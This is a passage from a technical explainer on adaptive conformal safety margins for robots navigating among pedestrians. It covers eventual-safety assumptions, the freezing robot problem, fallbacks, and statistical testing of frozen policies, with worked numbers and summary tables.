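Telescoping works as before, but something has to stop λ from falling forever. An infinite margin did this for adaptive conformal inference, because it can't miss. Decisions have no such automatic floor, so Lekeufack and colleagues assume one. They call a set of decisions *eventually safe* if there is some setting λ_safe such that, whenever λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no more than ε, whatever happens. The K steps give the robot time to slow down or turn. The average loss after t steps is then at most

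ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

Suppose λ = 1 is full speed, λ = 0 is standing still, η = 0.1, and the robot needs eight steps, or two seconds, to stop. The extra term is then (10 + 8)/t, which is 0.018 after 1,000 steps. If the safe setting is an infinite margin and K is 1, the formula reduces to the one for adaptive margins.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested a robot crossing a busy square in one recorded scene of the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead videos. In this test a larger λ made the robot more cautious, and the controller aimed for an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

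| Planner | Time to goal (s) | Closest distance (m) | Free of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 | 0.16 | No |
| Adaptive forecast margins, step sizes 0 to 0.1 | 24.7–27.2 | 0.08–0.80 | No |
| Adaptive caution, step size 50 | 20.0 | 0.61 | No |
| Adaptive caution, step sizes 100 to 1,000 | 16.2–17.4 | 1.12–1.27 | Yes |
| Always very cautious | Never arrived | 2.27 | Yes |

Adapting the caution worked better here than adapting the margins, but every row uses the same start, goal and video, so the comparison is a single example. The people were recorded on video and couldn't react to the robot.

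A second simulation did include feedback from the decision. A robot picks items from a conveyor belt and chooses the belt's speed. The chance of dropping an item is 0.2 times the speed, so a speed of 0.25 gives the target failure rate of 5%, but the controller isn't given this relationship. In 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps each, it kept the average failure rate within 5% and performed as well as a controller that was given the right speed.

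### Is any setting always safe enough?

The belt easily meets the assumption that a safe setting exists, because almost nothing is dropped at low speed. For a robot among people, the assumption has to hold however they might react, including to the robot's caution. Lekeufack and colleagues say that the existence of a safe setting isn't guaranteed in general and depends on knowledge of the application. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) makes the same assumption for several robots that each run their own controller.

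Standing still doesn't keep people away from a robot. In Lekeufack and colleagues' test, the adaptive margins sometimes left the robot with no path, and pedestrians ran into it after it stopped. This happened partly because the pedestrians were recordings and couldn't react to the robot, whereas most real people would walk around it. But a robot that stops on a crowded pavement will still have people within half a metre. Children may also gather round a delivery robot because it stops for them, in which case its caution increases the close encounters that the loss counts.

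If the assumption fails, the controller keeps lowering λ without limit. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, each step with someone too close lowers λ by 0.095, and each clear step raises it by 0.005. If a robot starts at λ = 1 and is surrounded for one minute, λ falls to about −22, and the robot then needs 18 minutes of clear steps before it moves again. The engineer could stop λ from going below zero, but this would break the telescoping sum, as it did for the working rate.

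A different loss can make the assumption true. Suppose the loss is 1 only when the robot is moving and someone is within half a metre. A stationary robot then has no loss, whatever people do, so the safe setting exists as long as the robot can always stop within K steps. This guarantee covers the robot's own conduct, but not people who walk into it while it is stationary. This loss is reasonable for a slow delivery robot on a pavement, but much less so for a car, which can cause a crash by stopping in the middle of a junction.

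### Outcomes the robot doesn't see

Both kinds of update depend on whether each forecast was right. A robot often can't tell, because the pedestrian has walked behind a van or out of sensor range. If it skips the update in those cases, the margin reflects only the outcomes it saw.

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem, in which a robot arm learns a task from a human expert who corrects it only some of the time. The method updates the margin directly instead of updating a working rate, an approach statisticians call quantile tracking. The robot changes the margin only when it sees an outcome, and divides the change by p, the chance of seeing it, to make up for the outcomes it doesn't see. For example, with a step size of 5 centimetres, a 10% target miss rate and outcomes visible half the time, a visible miss widens the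 margin by 9 centimetres instead of 4.5, and a visible hit narrows it by 1 centimetre instead of 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues state their long-run bound for any sequence of data, but it can hold only on average over which outcomes the robot sees, because the margin would never widen if every miss happened out of sight. The correction also requires that, in any given situation, a miss is as likely to be visible as a hit. This is doubtful for pedestrians, because someone who suddenly turns and disappears behind a van causes a forecast error that the robot can't see. A robot that swerves away from people may also lose sight of those who react to the swerve.

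They tested the update on share prices, showing the true price only 10% of the time and aiming for 90% coverage. With small and medium step sizes, dividing by p kept coverage near the target with fairly narrow intervals. With the largest step size, the division barely changed coverage but made the intervals much wider, because it counts each observation ten times, so a single one can move the margin a long way. On the robot arm, the intervals grew when the expert switched from wiping in a straight line to a zigzag, and the robot asked for help more often.

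### Adaptive margins for a learned policy

Yao and colleagues feed the margins to a neural network that chooses the robot's velocity directly, rather than using them as strict limits. For each pedestrian and each of five look-ahead steps, the software maintains three margins, with step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 metres, and favours those with the best recent record. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.1 metres, a miss widens the margin by 9 centimetres and a hit narrows it by 1 centimetre. The margins contained the pedestrians' actual positions 90.2% to 92.3% of the time, depending on the look-ahead step.

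The network received the margins as inputs, and training also limited how far the robot went, on average, into the areas around people's current positions and their forecast positions for the next two steps. Most of the drop in collisions came from this limit. The margins alone lowered the collision rate from 7.33% to 5.92%, and adding the limit lowered it to 2.93%. Trips also took longer, averaging 12.9 seconds without either, 13.4 with the margins alone and 17.5 with both. Loosening the limit threefold cut the average to 13.0 seconds but raised the collision rate to 6.24%.

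The long-run bound here applies to the forecasts but not to the robot's safety, since nothing makes the network keep the robot outside the margins. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) likewise gives the controller a conformal measure of uncertainty as a signal.

In Yao and colleagues' main tests, the simulated pedestrians avoided one another but ignored the robot, so the robot's own policy did not cause the changes in crowd behaviour it coped with. A further test varied whether people reacted to the robot. A robot trained among people who ignored it collided in 0.08% of runs when people moved out of its way. A robot trained among people who moved out of its way collided in 0.93% of runs with similar people, but in 49.52% of runs with people who ignored it.

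The second robot had learned to rely on others to make room. Its adaptive margins did not protect it, even though they could widen as soon as forecasts went wrong. Yao and colleagues recommend training among people who don't react, since some real pedestrians are looking at their phones. Such training works when people's reactions help the robot, as in the simulation. It would be less cautious than it sounds if real people reacted by hurrying across the robot's path.

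### Swerving

An adaptive margin changes during the episode, while people are watching the robot, so it can set off reactions that a fixed margin would not. Suppose the forecaster misjudges a pedestrian's movement and the margin widens. The robot's current path no longer keeps enough distance, so the robot swerves to the other side. The pedestrian, who was about to step to that side, hesitates. The forecaster predicted neither the swerve nor the hesitation, so its forecast is wrong again and the margin widens further.

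Even without such a reaction, the update tends to make the margin cycle. With a 5% target, the margin shrinks a little at each of 19 steps and then jumps back after a miss, which at four steps per second happens about every five seconds. If two routes around a group are nearly equal in length, the robot may switch to the wider route after each jump and return as the margin shrinks. The size of the jump depends on the past scores. Moving from the 950th to the 960th smallest of 999 scores may add a few centimetres, but moving among the largest few may add metres.

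Delayed feedback makes the jumps larger. Suppose a pedestrian suddenly turns, and the robot forecasts up to three seconds ahead. The last 12 three-second forecasts all assumed that the pedestrian would walk straight on, and the robot can check them only one at a time over the next three seconds. With γ = 0.01 and a starting rate of 0.05, Dixit and colleagues' check makes the margin infinite after six misses. It then counts the remaining old forecasts as hits, and the margin is finite again about 3.5 seconds later. If the robot instead checks each forecast against its own stored margin, all 12 count as misses, and the margin stays infinite for about half a minute. The second check is more accurate, but it has this drawback when the step size applies to a working rate. Guo and colleagues also use stored margins, but they adjust the margin directly in metres and correct for the accumulated surplus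 of misses.

Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulated crowds, with ten trials per setting. With eight pedestrians walking towards the robot, Dixit and colleagues' planner took an average of 102 seconds, against 39 for CoCoNav, and never reached the goal within the time limit. In a crowd moving in all directions, it took a long, looping detour and its speed changed rapidly. Its margins repeatedly became infinite. When Guo and colleagues kept their own planner and changed only the update rule, the working-rate version reached the goal in two of ten trials, while two versions that adjust the margin directly reached it in all ten. Those two versions each collided in two trials, and the working-rate version collided in one.

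These results show that adaptive margins can make a robot swerve and stall. They don't show how much of the swerving came from people's reactions, because a forecaster that is inaccurate for other reasons produces the same pattern. Huang and colleagues' comparison, where the more cautious adaptive method was the slowest of the four when replanning at every step, doesn't separate these causes either. Yao and colleagues' simulator could help an engineer to do so by running the same crowd twice, once with people who see the robot and once with people who don't, and comparing how often the margin jumps.

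## What long-run coverage says about one episode

An adaptive margin keeps the share of missed time steps close to its target over a long sequence, however people react, but a pedestrian usually meets the robot in a single episode. Suppose a delivery robot drives 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each and its margin misses exactly 1% of the time, for 1,000 misses in total. Those misses could be spread one per episode, so that the margin never holds for a whole episode, or concentrated in ten episodes of 100 misses each, so that it holds throughout the other 990. Long-run coverage is 99% in both cases. If misses fell independently, about 63% of episodes would contain at least one.

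A much stricter target protects more episodes but can stop the robot from planning for long stretches. With a target miss rate of 0.01% and a step size of 0.01, the robot can have at most 11 misses in 100,000 steps, so at least 989 of the 1,000 episodes have none. But a single miss lowers the working rate from 0.0001 to about −0.0099, and each hit raises it by only 0.000001. The margin is then infinite for about 9,900 steps, so the robot can't plan a path for 99 episodes.

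### Calm steps pay for difficult ones

The long-run bound gives every step the same weight. Suppose the robot is within 2 metres of somebody for 10 of the 100 steps in each episode. All 1,000 misses could fall in those 10,000 steps, so the miss rate would be 10% when a miss matters most. Misses probably are more common then, because people react most to a nearby robot.

The update rule also narrows the margin before an encounter. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, 90 calm steps without a miss raise the working rate from 0.05 to 0.095. If the robot has 999 past scores, its margin falls from the 950th smallest score to the 905th just as it reaches the person. The past scores may also come from the calm stretch. The adaptive planners in Huang and colleagues' comparison kept scores from the last 30 steps, or 7.5 seconds. A window that short soon fills with scores from the encounter, but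 the first margins are still based on scores from before it.

Waiting has the same effect. If a robot stands at the kerb for a minute while everyone walks predictably, it records 240 hits at four time steps per second. Those hits raise the working rate by 0.12, enough to offset 12 later misses.

### Margins that meet the target without protecting anyone

A margin that is infinite at 95% of steps and zero at the other 5% has 95% long-run coverage without any data or forecaster. The robot can't move most of the time, and when it can, it has no protection against forecast errors. The long-run bound allows this because the proof by Gibbs and Candès relies on margins that become infinite after too many misses. Newer work keeps the convention of infinite margins. *When World Models Lie* (2026), for example, uses it to calibrate the errors of a learned model that predicts the results of a robot's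 actions.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, studied how strongly a strict limit on the long-run average pushes a method towards such margins. They require the share of misses after T steps to be within κ/T^β of the target, where κ and β are constants and a larger β makes the limit stricter. The number of misses may therefore differ from its target by at most κ × T^(1−β). The adaptive rule with a fixed step size satisfies the strictest version, β = 1, which keeps the number of misses within κ of its target however long the robot runs.

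Even a perfect margin does not satisfy that version. If each step independently has a 5% chance of a miss, the number of misses in 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 22. To hold the total within, say, five of the target, a method must deliberately use the wrong margin, widening it after too many misses and narrowing it after too few until a forecast misses.

Their own method shows this. It uses ordinary split conformal prediction until the next outcome could break the limit, and then outputs either an infinite margin or an empty one. With a 10% target and the tightest limit they allow (half a miss), eight or nine of every ten margins are infinite and one comes from the data. If the forecast error stays within that margin, the next margin is empty, which forces the miss that the target requires.

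Gui and colleagues proved that the limit has almost no effect on coverage for β up to ½. Above ½, the number of steps at which the best possible method differs from one with exactly the right coverage grows in proportion to T^β, which for β = 1 is a fixed share of all steps, however long the run. In 500 simulated runs of 250,000 steps with independent data, the adaptive rule, with step sizes that shrink over time, built up errors faster than their method at all three values of β they compared. The simulated data did not respond to the margin, so these results can't be used to estimate the limit's effect on coverage among pedestrians.

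A robot has no safety reason to force misses. One version of the result has separate limits on too many and too few misses, and the looser limit determines the cost. An engineer can therefore keep a strict limit on too many misses and drop the limit on too few, and the cost grows no faster than the cost of learning the margin from data.

### One update per episode

An engineer can also apply the adaptive rule to whole episodes. The score is then the largest error in the episode, as in Cleaveland and colleagues' calibration, and the rule updates the working rate once, after the episode ends. The same telescoping sum then limits how many episodes contain a miss. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, at most 56 of 1,000 episodes contain one, whatever people do. If the rule updated the rate at every time step with the same target, all 1,000 episodes could contain a miss.

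The robot can now widen the margin during an episode when someone behaves oddly, because an error inside the original margin is also inside a wider one. The engineer must still update the working rate using the original margin.

This method learns slowly because each episode provides only one score. If the working rate falls below zero, the robot has no path for whole episodes, and if every finite margin failed, it would park for 19 episodes after each one it drove. The result is also an average, so if rush hour accounts for 5% of episodes, the margin could fail in every rush-hour episode and still meet its target.

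### Carrying the working rate over or resetting it

A robot that updates its working rate at every step needs a starting value for each episode. Dixit and colleagues wrote their algorithm as one endless loop, which leaves open whether the robot should carry over the last value or reset it.

If the car resets its working rate to 0.05 before each 44-step crossing, it can miss at most eight times per crossing, as calculated earlier. But it could miss eight times in every crossing, for a long-run miss rate of 18%. If it carries the working rate over from one crossing to the next, it can miss at most 2,206 times in 1,000 crossings, just over 5% of the steps. However, 20 crossings without a miss raise the working rate from 0.05 to 0.49, and the bound then allows a miss at every step of the next crossing.

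Capping the working rate at its target of 0.05 avoids both problems. The cap can only lower the rate, and a lower rate never allows more misses, so the total of 2,206 still holds. Each crossing then starts at 0.05 or below, so the limit of eight per crossing also holds. With the cap, the car keeps wider margins, and its coverage in calm streets will exceed 95%. The floor at zero that Dixit and colleagues used has the opposite effect, because it can only raise the rate.

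### Short windows and particular situations

With the cap in place, the telescoping sum can start at any step, so any window of 100 steps contains at most 11 misses. This bound is much weaker than a 5% miss rate, and tightening it requires a larger step size, which makes the margin jump.

Another group of methods controls regret over every time interval. Regret is the method's total loss minus that of the best fixed margin in hindsight. The loss is usually the distance between the score and the margin, weighted more heavily when the margin was too small. Gui and colleagues point out that low regret doesn't by itself imply coverage. If every score is 0.50 metres and the margin is always 0.49, the loss is tiny, but the margin is too small every time.

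A more direct repair is to control coverage within each situation. The robot can keep a separate working rate for steps when somebody is within 2 metres, and update it only at those steps. With a 1% target, a starting rate of 0.01 and a step size of 0.01, the 10,000 close steps in the earlier example can contain at most 102 misses instead of 1,000. Gui and colleagues describe more general methods that control coverage in many groups at once. Some of these methods need the score distribution to be smooth.

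The robot has to choose the group when it makes the forecast, before it knows how the person will move. Results are weak for rare groups. For example, the same settings allow two misses, or 4%, in 50 encounters with cyclists at dusk. A separate rate for close steps also makes planning harder, because two misses in quick succession make the margin infinite for the next 98 close steps, when people are nearby and the robot most needs a path.

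### From coverage to no collision

All these bounds are about forecast errors. To conclude that a robot will keep its distance from people in a particular episode, an engineer has to establish four things:

1. The margin covers this episode, so everyone's real position stays within it.
2. A plan that satisfies the margins exists at every step.
3. The robot executes the plan for which the guarantee was computed.
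4. If no such plan exists, the fallback keeps the robot clear of people.

If items 1 to 3 hold, the triangle inequality ensures that the robot keeps its distance. When the planner finds no path, safety depends on the fallback, and its failures can add to those of the margin. Suppose the margin fails in 5% of episodes, the planner finds no path in 10%, and a fifth of the episodes without a path end with the robot too close to someone. Up to 5% + 2% = 7% of episodes can then be unsafe, although the engineer calibrated for 5%.

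### Does the margin cover this episode?

An adaptive margin's guarantee is an average over all steps, so it does not give a probability for any one episode. Coverage during a single crossing can be much lower than that average. Methods that calibrate on whole episodes do give a probability for a new episode drawn from the same conditions, although it still averages over the people the robot might meet.

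A miss usually does not lead to a collision. Suppose the car stays exactly 1.2 metres from a pedestrian's forecast position, to leave a 0.7-metre margin and a half-metre safety distance, and the forecast is wrong by 0.9 metres. The pedestrian is within half a metre of the car only if the error points within about 22 degrees of the car, which is about one direction in eight. The share of such errors is larger if people tend to cut in front of the car, and smaller if they tend to move away from it.

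Experiments also show that coverage can differ widely from the share of runs without a collision. In Huang and colleagues' tests with replanning at every step, the offline method had the lowest coverage and was the only one without a failed run. The differences were too small to show that higher coverage did harm, but Huang and colleagues observed that the wide margins of the most cautious adaptive method restricted the planner too much and pushed the robot off course. At 14% to 17% of steps with conformal margins, the robot stood where someone would be within the next 1.25 seconds, yet at least 96% of runs had no collision.

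### When no path satisfies the margins

A pedestrian in the middle of a 2-metre pavement is 1 metre from each edge. A robot that has to stay 1.2 metres from the forecast position can't pass, even if the person would step aside. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, a 2010 paper on navigation in dense crowds, Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is dense enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

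They argued that better forecasts of each person would not solve this. People get through crowds because they make room for one another, and a planner that forecasts each person separately leaves out that cooperation. The interaction that an engineer treats as a source of error when setting margins is therefore also what creates a path. A larger calibrated margin makes freezing more likely, and a frozen robot never observes how people would have made room for it.

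Two robots can also freeze each other, as some of the vehicles did in Binny and Dixit's test. If each waits for the other to clear its margin, neither moves. An adaptive margin can end the deadlock, because a stationary neighbour is easy to forecast and the margin shrinks with each hit. But the robot then sets off with a small margin just as the other starts to move.

The 2024 survey by Lindemann and colleagues reports a solution for planners with a shrinking horizon, which have a fixed finishing time and plan one step fewer each time. After the robot carries out the first command, the rest of the old plan is an obvious candidate for the new one. It can fail only if a new forecast places someone in the robot's path.

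Yu and colleagues avoid this by jointly calibrating the forecasts made at all earlier times. A 20-step mission has 210 pairs of a forecast time and a later time being forecast. Their single score is the largest normalised error over all pairs and all people. If the score is within its limit, each person stays inside every region drawn for them, old and new. A path is therefore safe if, at each moment, it avoids at least one of the regions drawn for each person at that moment, so the rest of the old plan remains acceptable.

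*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) also relaxes the planner's constraints gradually as new regions arrive, so that a robot with a path at one step still has one at the next. Neither method creates a path if the pavement is blocked at the start. Their calibration also assumes that the new episode resembles the old ones, which may not hold when people react to the robot.

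Without such a method, a theorem that assumes the planner finds a path at every step may not apply to much of what the robot does. Dixit and colleagues counted successes in their frisbee test only among cases where the planner found a solution, so the results don't show how the other cases ended.

### Executing a different plan

A guarantee applies to a policy, including how often the robot replans. The 2022 proof by Lindemann and colleagues allows for replanning at every step, while Huang and colleagues' bound no longer holds if the robot replans before finishing a plan.

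Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues proved their result for a sequence of commands chosen before the episode starts, but their quadcopter computes each command from its current position. Calibration within a round is still valid, because the recorded flights used the same replanning. The bound on how much a change of margin can raise the scores doesn't automatically apply to these flights, because it compares two fixed sequences of commands.

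An engineer can avoid most of these mismatches by calibrating on episodes in which the robot runs the same software it will use later, including its backup rules and any limits on the working rate. A larger safety distance can cover small errors in following the plan. If the wheels can leave the robot 5 centimetres off its planned path, the planner should add 5 centimetres to the safety distance.

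### What the robot does instead

When new observations rule out every new plan, Huang and colleagues' robot falls back on its most recent feasible one. While that plan lasts, this is more consistent than replanning, since the simulated people reacted to exactly that motion. But the robot often needs the fallback because someone moved unexpectedly, and coverage averaged over all situations overstates coverage when the fallback is used. Over the five steps of a plan, a robot and a pedestrian who each move at 1 metre per second can get 2.5 metres closer to each other.

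Many planners use slack variables, which let the planner violate a constraint for a penalty. If it cuts the required distance from 1.2 metres to 0.9, a covered episode guarantees only 0.2 metres between the car and the pedestrian instead of 0.5. The engineer can record the largest cut in each episode and report the distance still guaranteed.

Braking is the simplest fallback, and its safety depends on speed. A delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared stops within 25 centimetres. A car at 30 kilometres per hour needs more than 4 metres even if it brakes hard, so it has to start while the margins still leave it room to stop. The way Guo and colleagues account for steps with no certified action would also work for whole episodes in other planners.

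### Testing the final policy

Instead of arguing from margins, an engineer can freeze the policy, including its margin, planner and fallback, and test it over many independent episodes. If the chance of a collision were 1% per episode, the probability of 299 episodes without a collision would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. After 299 such episodes, the engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the chance is below 1%. A test that allows one collision needs 473 episodes to support the same conclusion, and a test that allows two needs 628. The engineer has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because continuing until the record looks good makes it more likely that the policy passes by luck.

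The test needs no forecaster, score or sensitivity bound. It includes people's reactions to the robot, episodes where the planner found no path, and misses that did no harm. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues similarly describes statistical verification as a way to check all but a small fraction of a system's behaviour when checking every case is impossible.

Most published tests are much too short for this. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the offline method had no collisions in 100 runs, which shows only that its collision rate in that simulator is below about 3%. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues flew 100 extra test episodes in each round, but the policy changed between rounds, so an engineer can't combine the results.

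The policy must also be the same in every test episode. An adaptive margin qualifies if the robot resets its working rate and past scores before each run, because every run then starts from the same state and follows the same rule. If they carry over, later episodes depend on earlier ones. Any change after the test creates a new policy that needs its own test. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. If an engineer tests 20 policies that each have a 1% collision rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

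In a street test of 299 episodes, a policy with a 1% collision rate would be expected to hit about three people, so the engineer should begin in simulation or on a closed course. A safety driver makes street tests less dangerous, but each intervention must count as a failure because the driver is not part of the final policy. Showing that the collision rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 collision-free episodes. For rates that low, a margin with a justified guarantee gives the engineer reason, before exposing anyone to risk, to expect the policy to pass.

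The bound applies if people behave as they did in the test. Otherwise, the collision rate can rise by up to the total variation distance between the distributions of test episodes and new episodes. If that distance is 0.02, a limit of 1% becomes 3%. Freezing the policy prevents shifts caused by the engineer's updates, but people can still adapt to it.

All but the last two rows of the table concern forecast errors, so the guarantees in those rows extend to safety only if the robot also has a path to follow.

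| Method | What the guarantee averages over | When it holds | What it assumes about reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating once | Calibration sets and new episodes | While new episodes resemble the calibration data | Changing the policy doesn't change the scores |
| Simulating reactions | Simulated episodes from the current scene | Once the plan and margins settle, while the robot follows that plan | Real people react like simulated ones |
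| Reweighting old data | Old recordings and new episodes | If the old policy was random, with known probabilities | People respond the same way to the same actions |
| Recalibrating in rounds | New episodes under the final policy | After the margin settles | People react the same way to the same policy, and mildly enough for the margin to settle |
| Widening by a sensitivity bound | Episodes in one round, with a chosen confidence | In every round, if the first margin is large enough | Reactions stay within the bound |
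| Adapting at every step | Time steps in a long sequence | After many steps | None |
| Adapting after every episode | Episodes in a long sequence | After many episodes | None |
| Adapting the robot's caution | Losses over a long sequence of steps | After many steps | Some setting is safe however people react |
| Testing a frozen policy | Episodes like those in the test | After the test, with a chosen confidence, until the policy changes | People behave as they did in the test |
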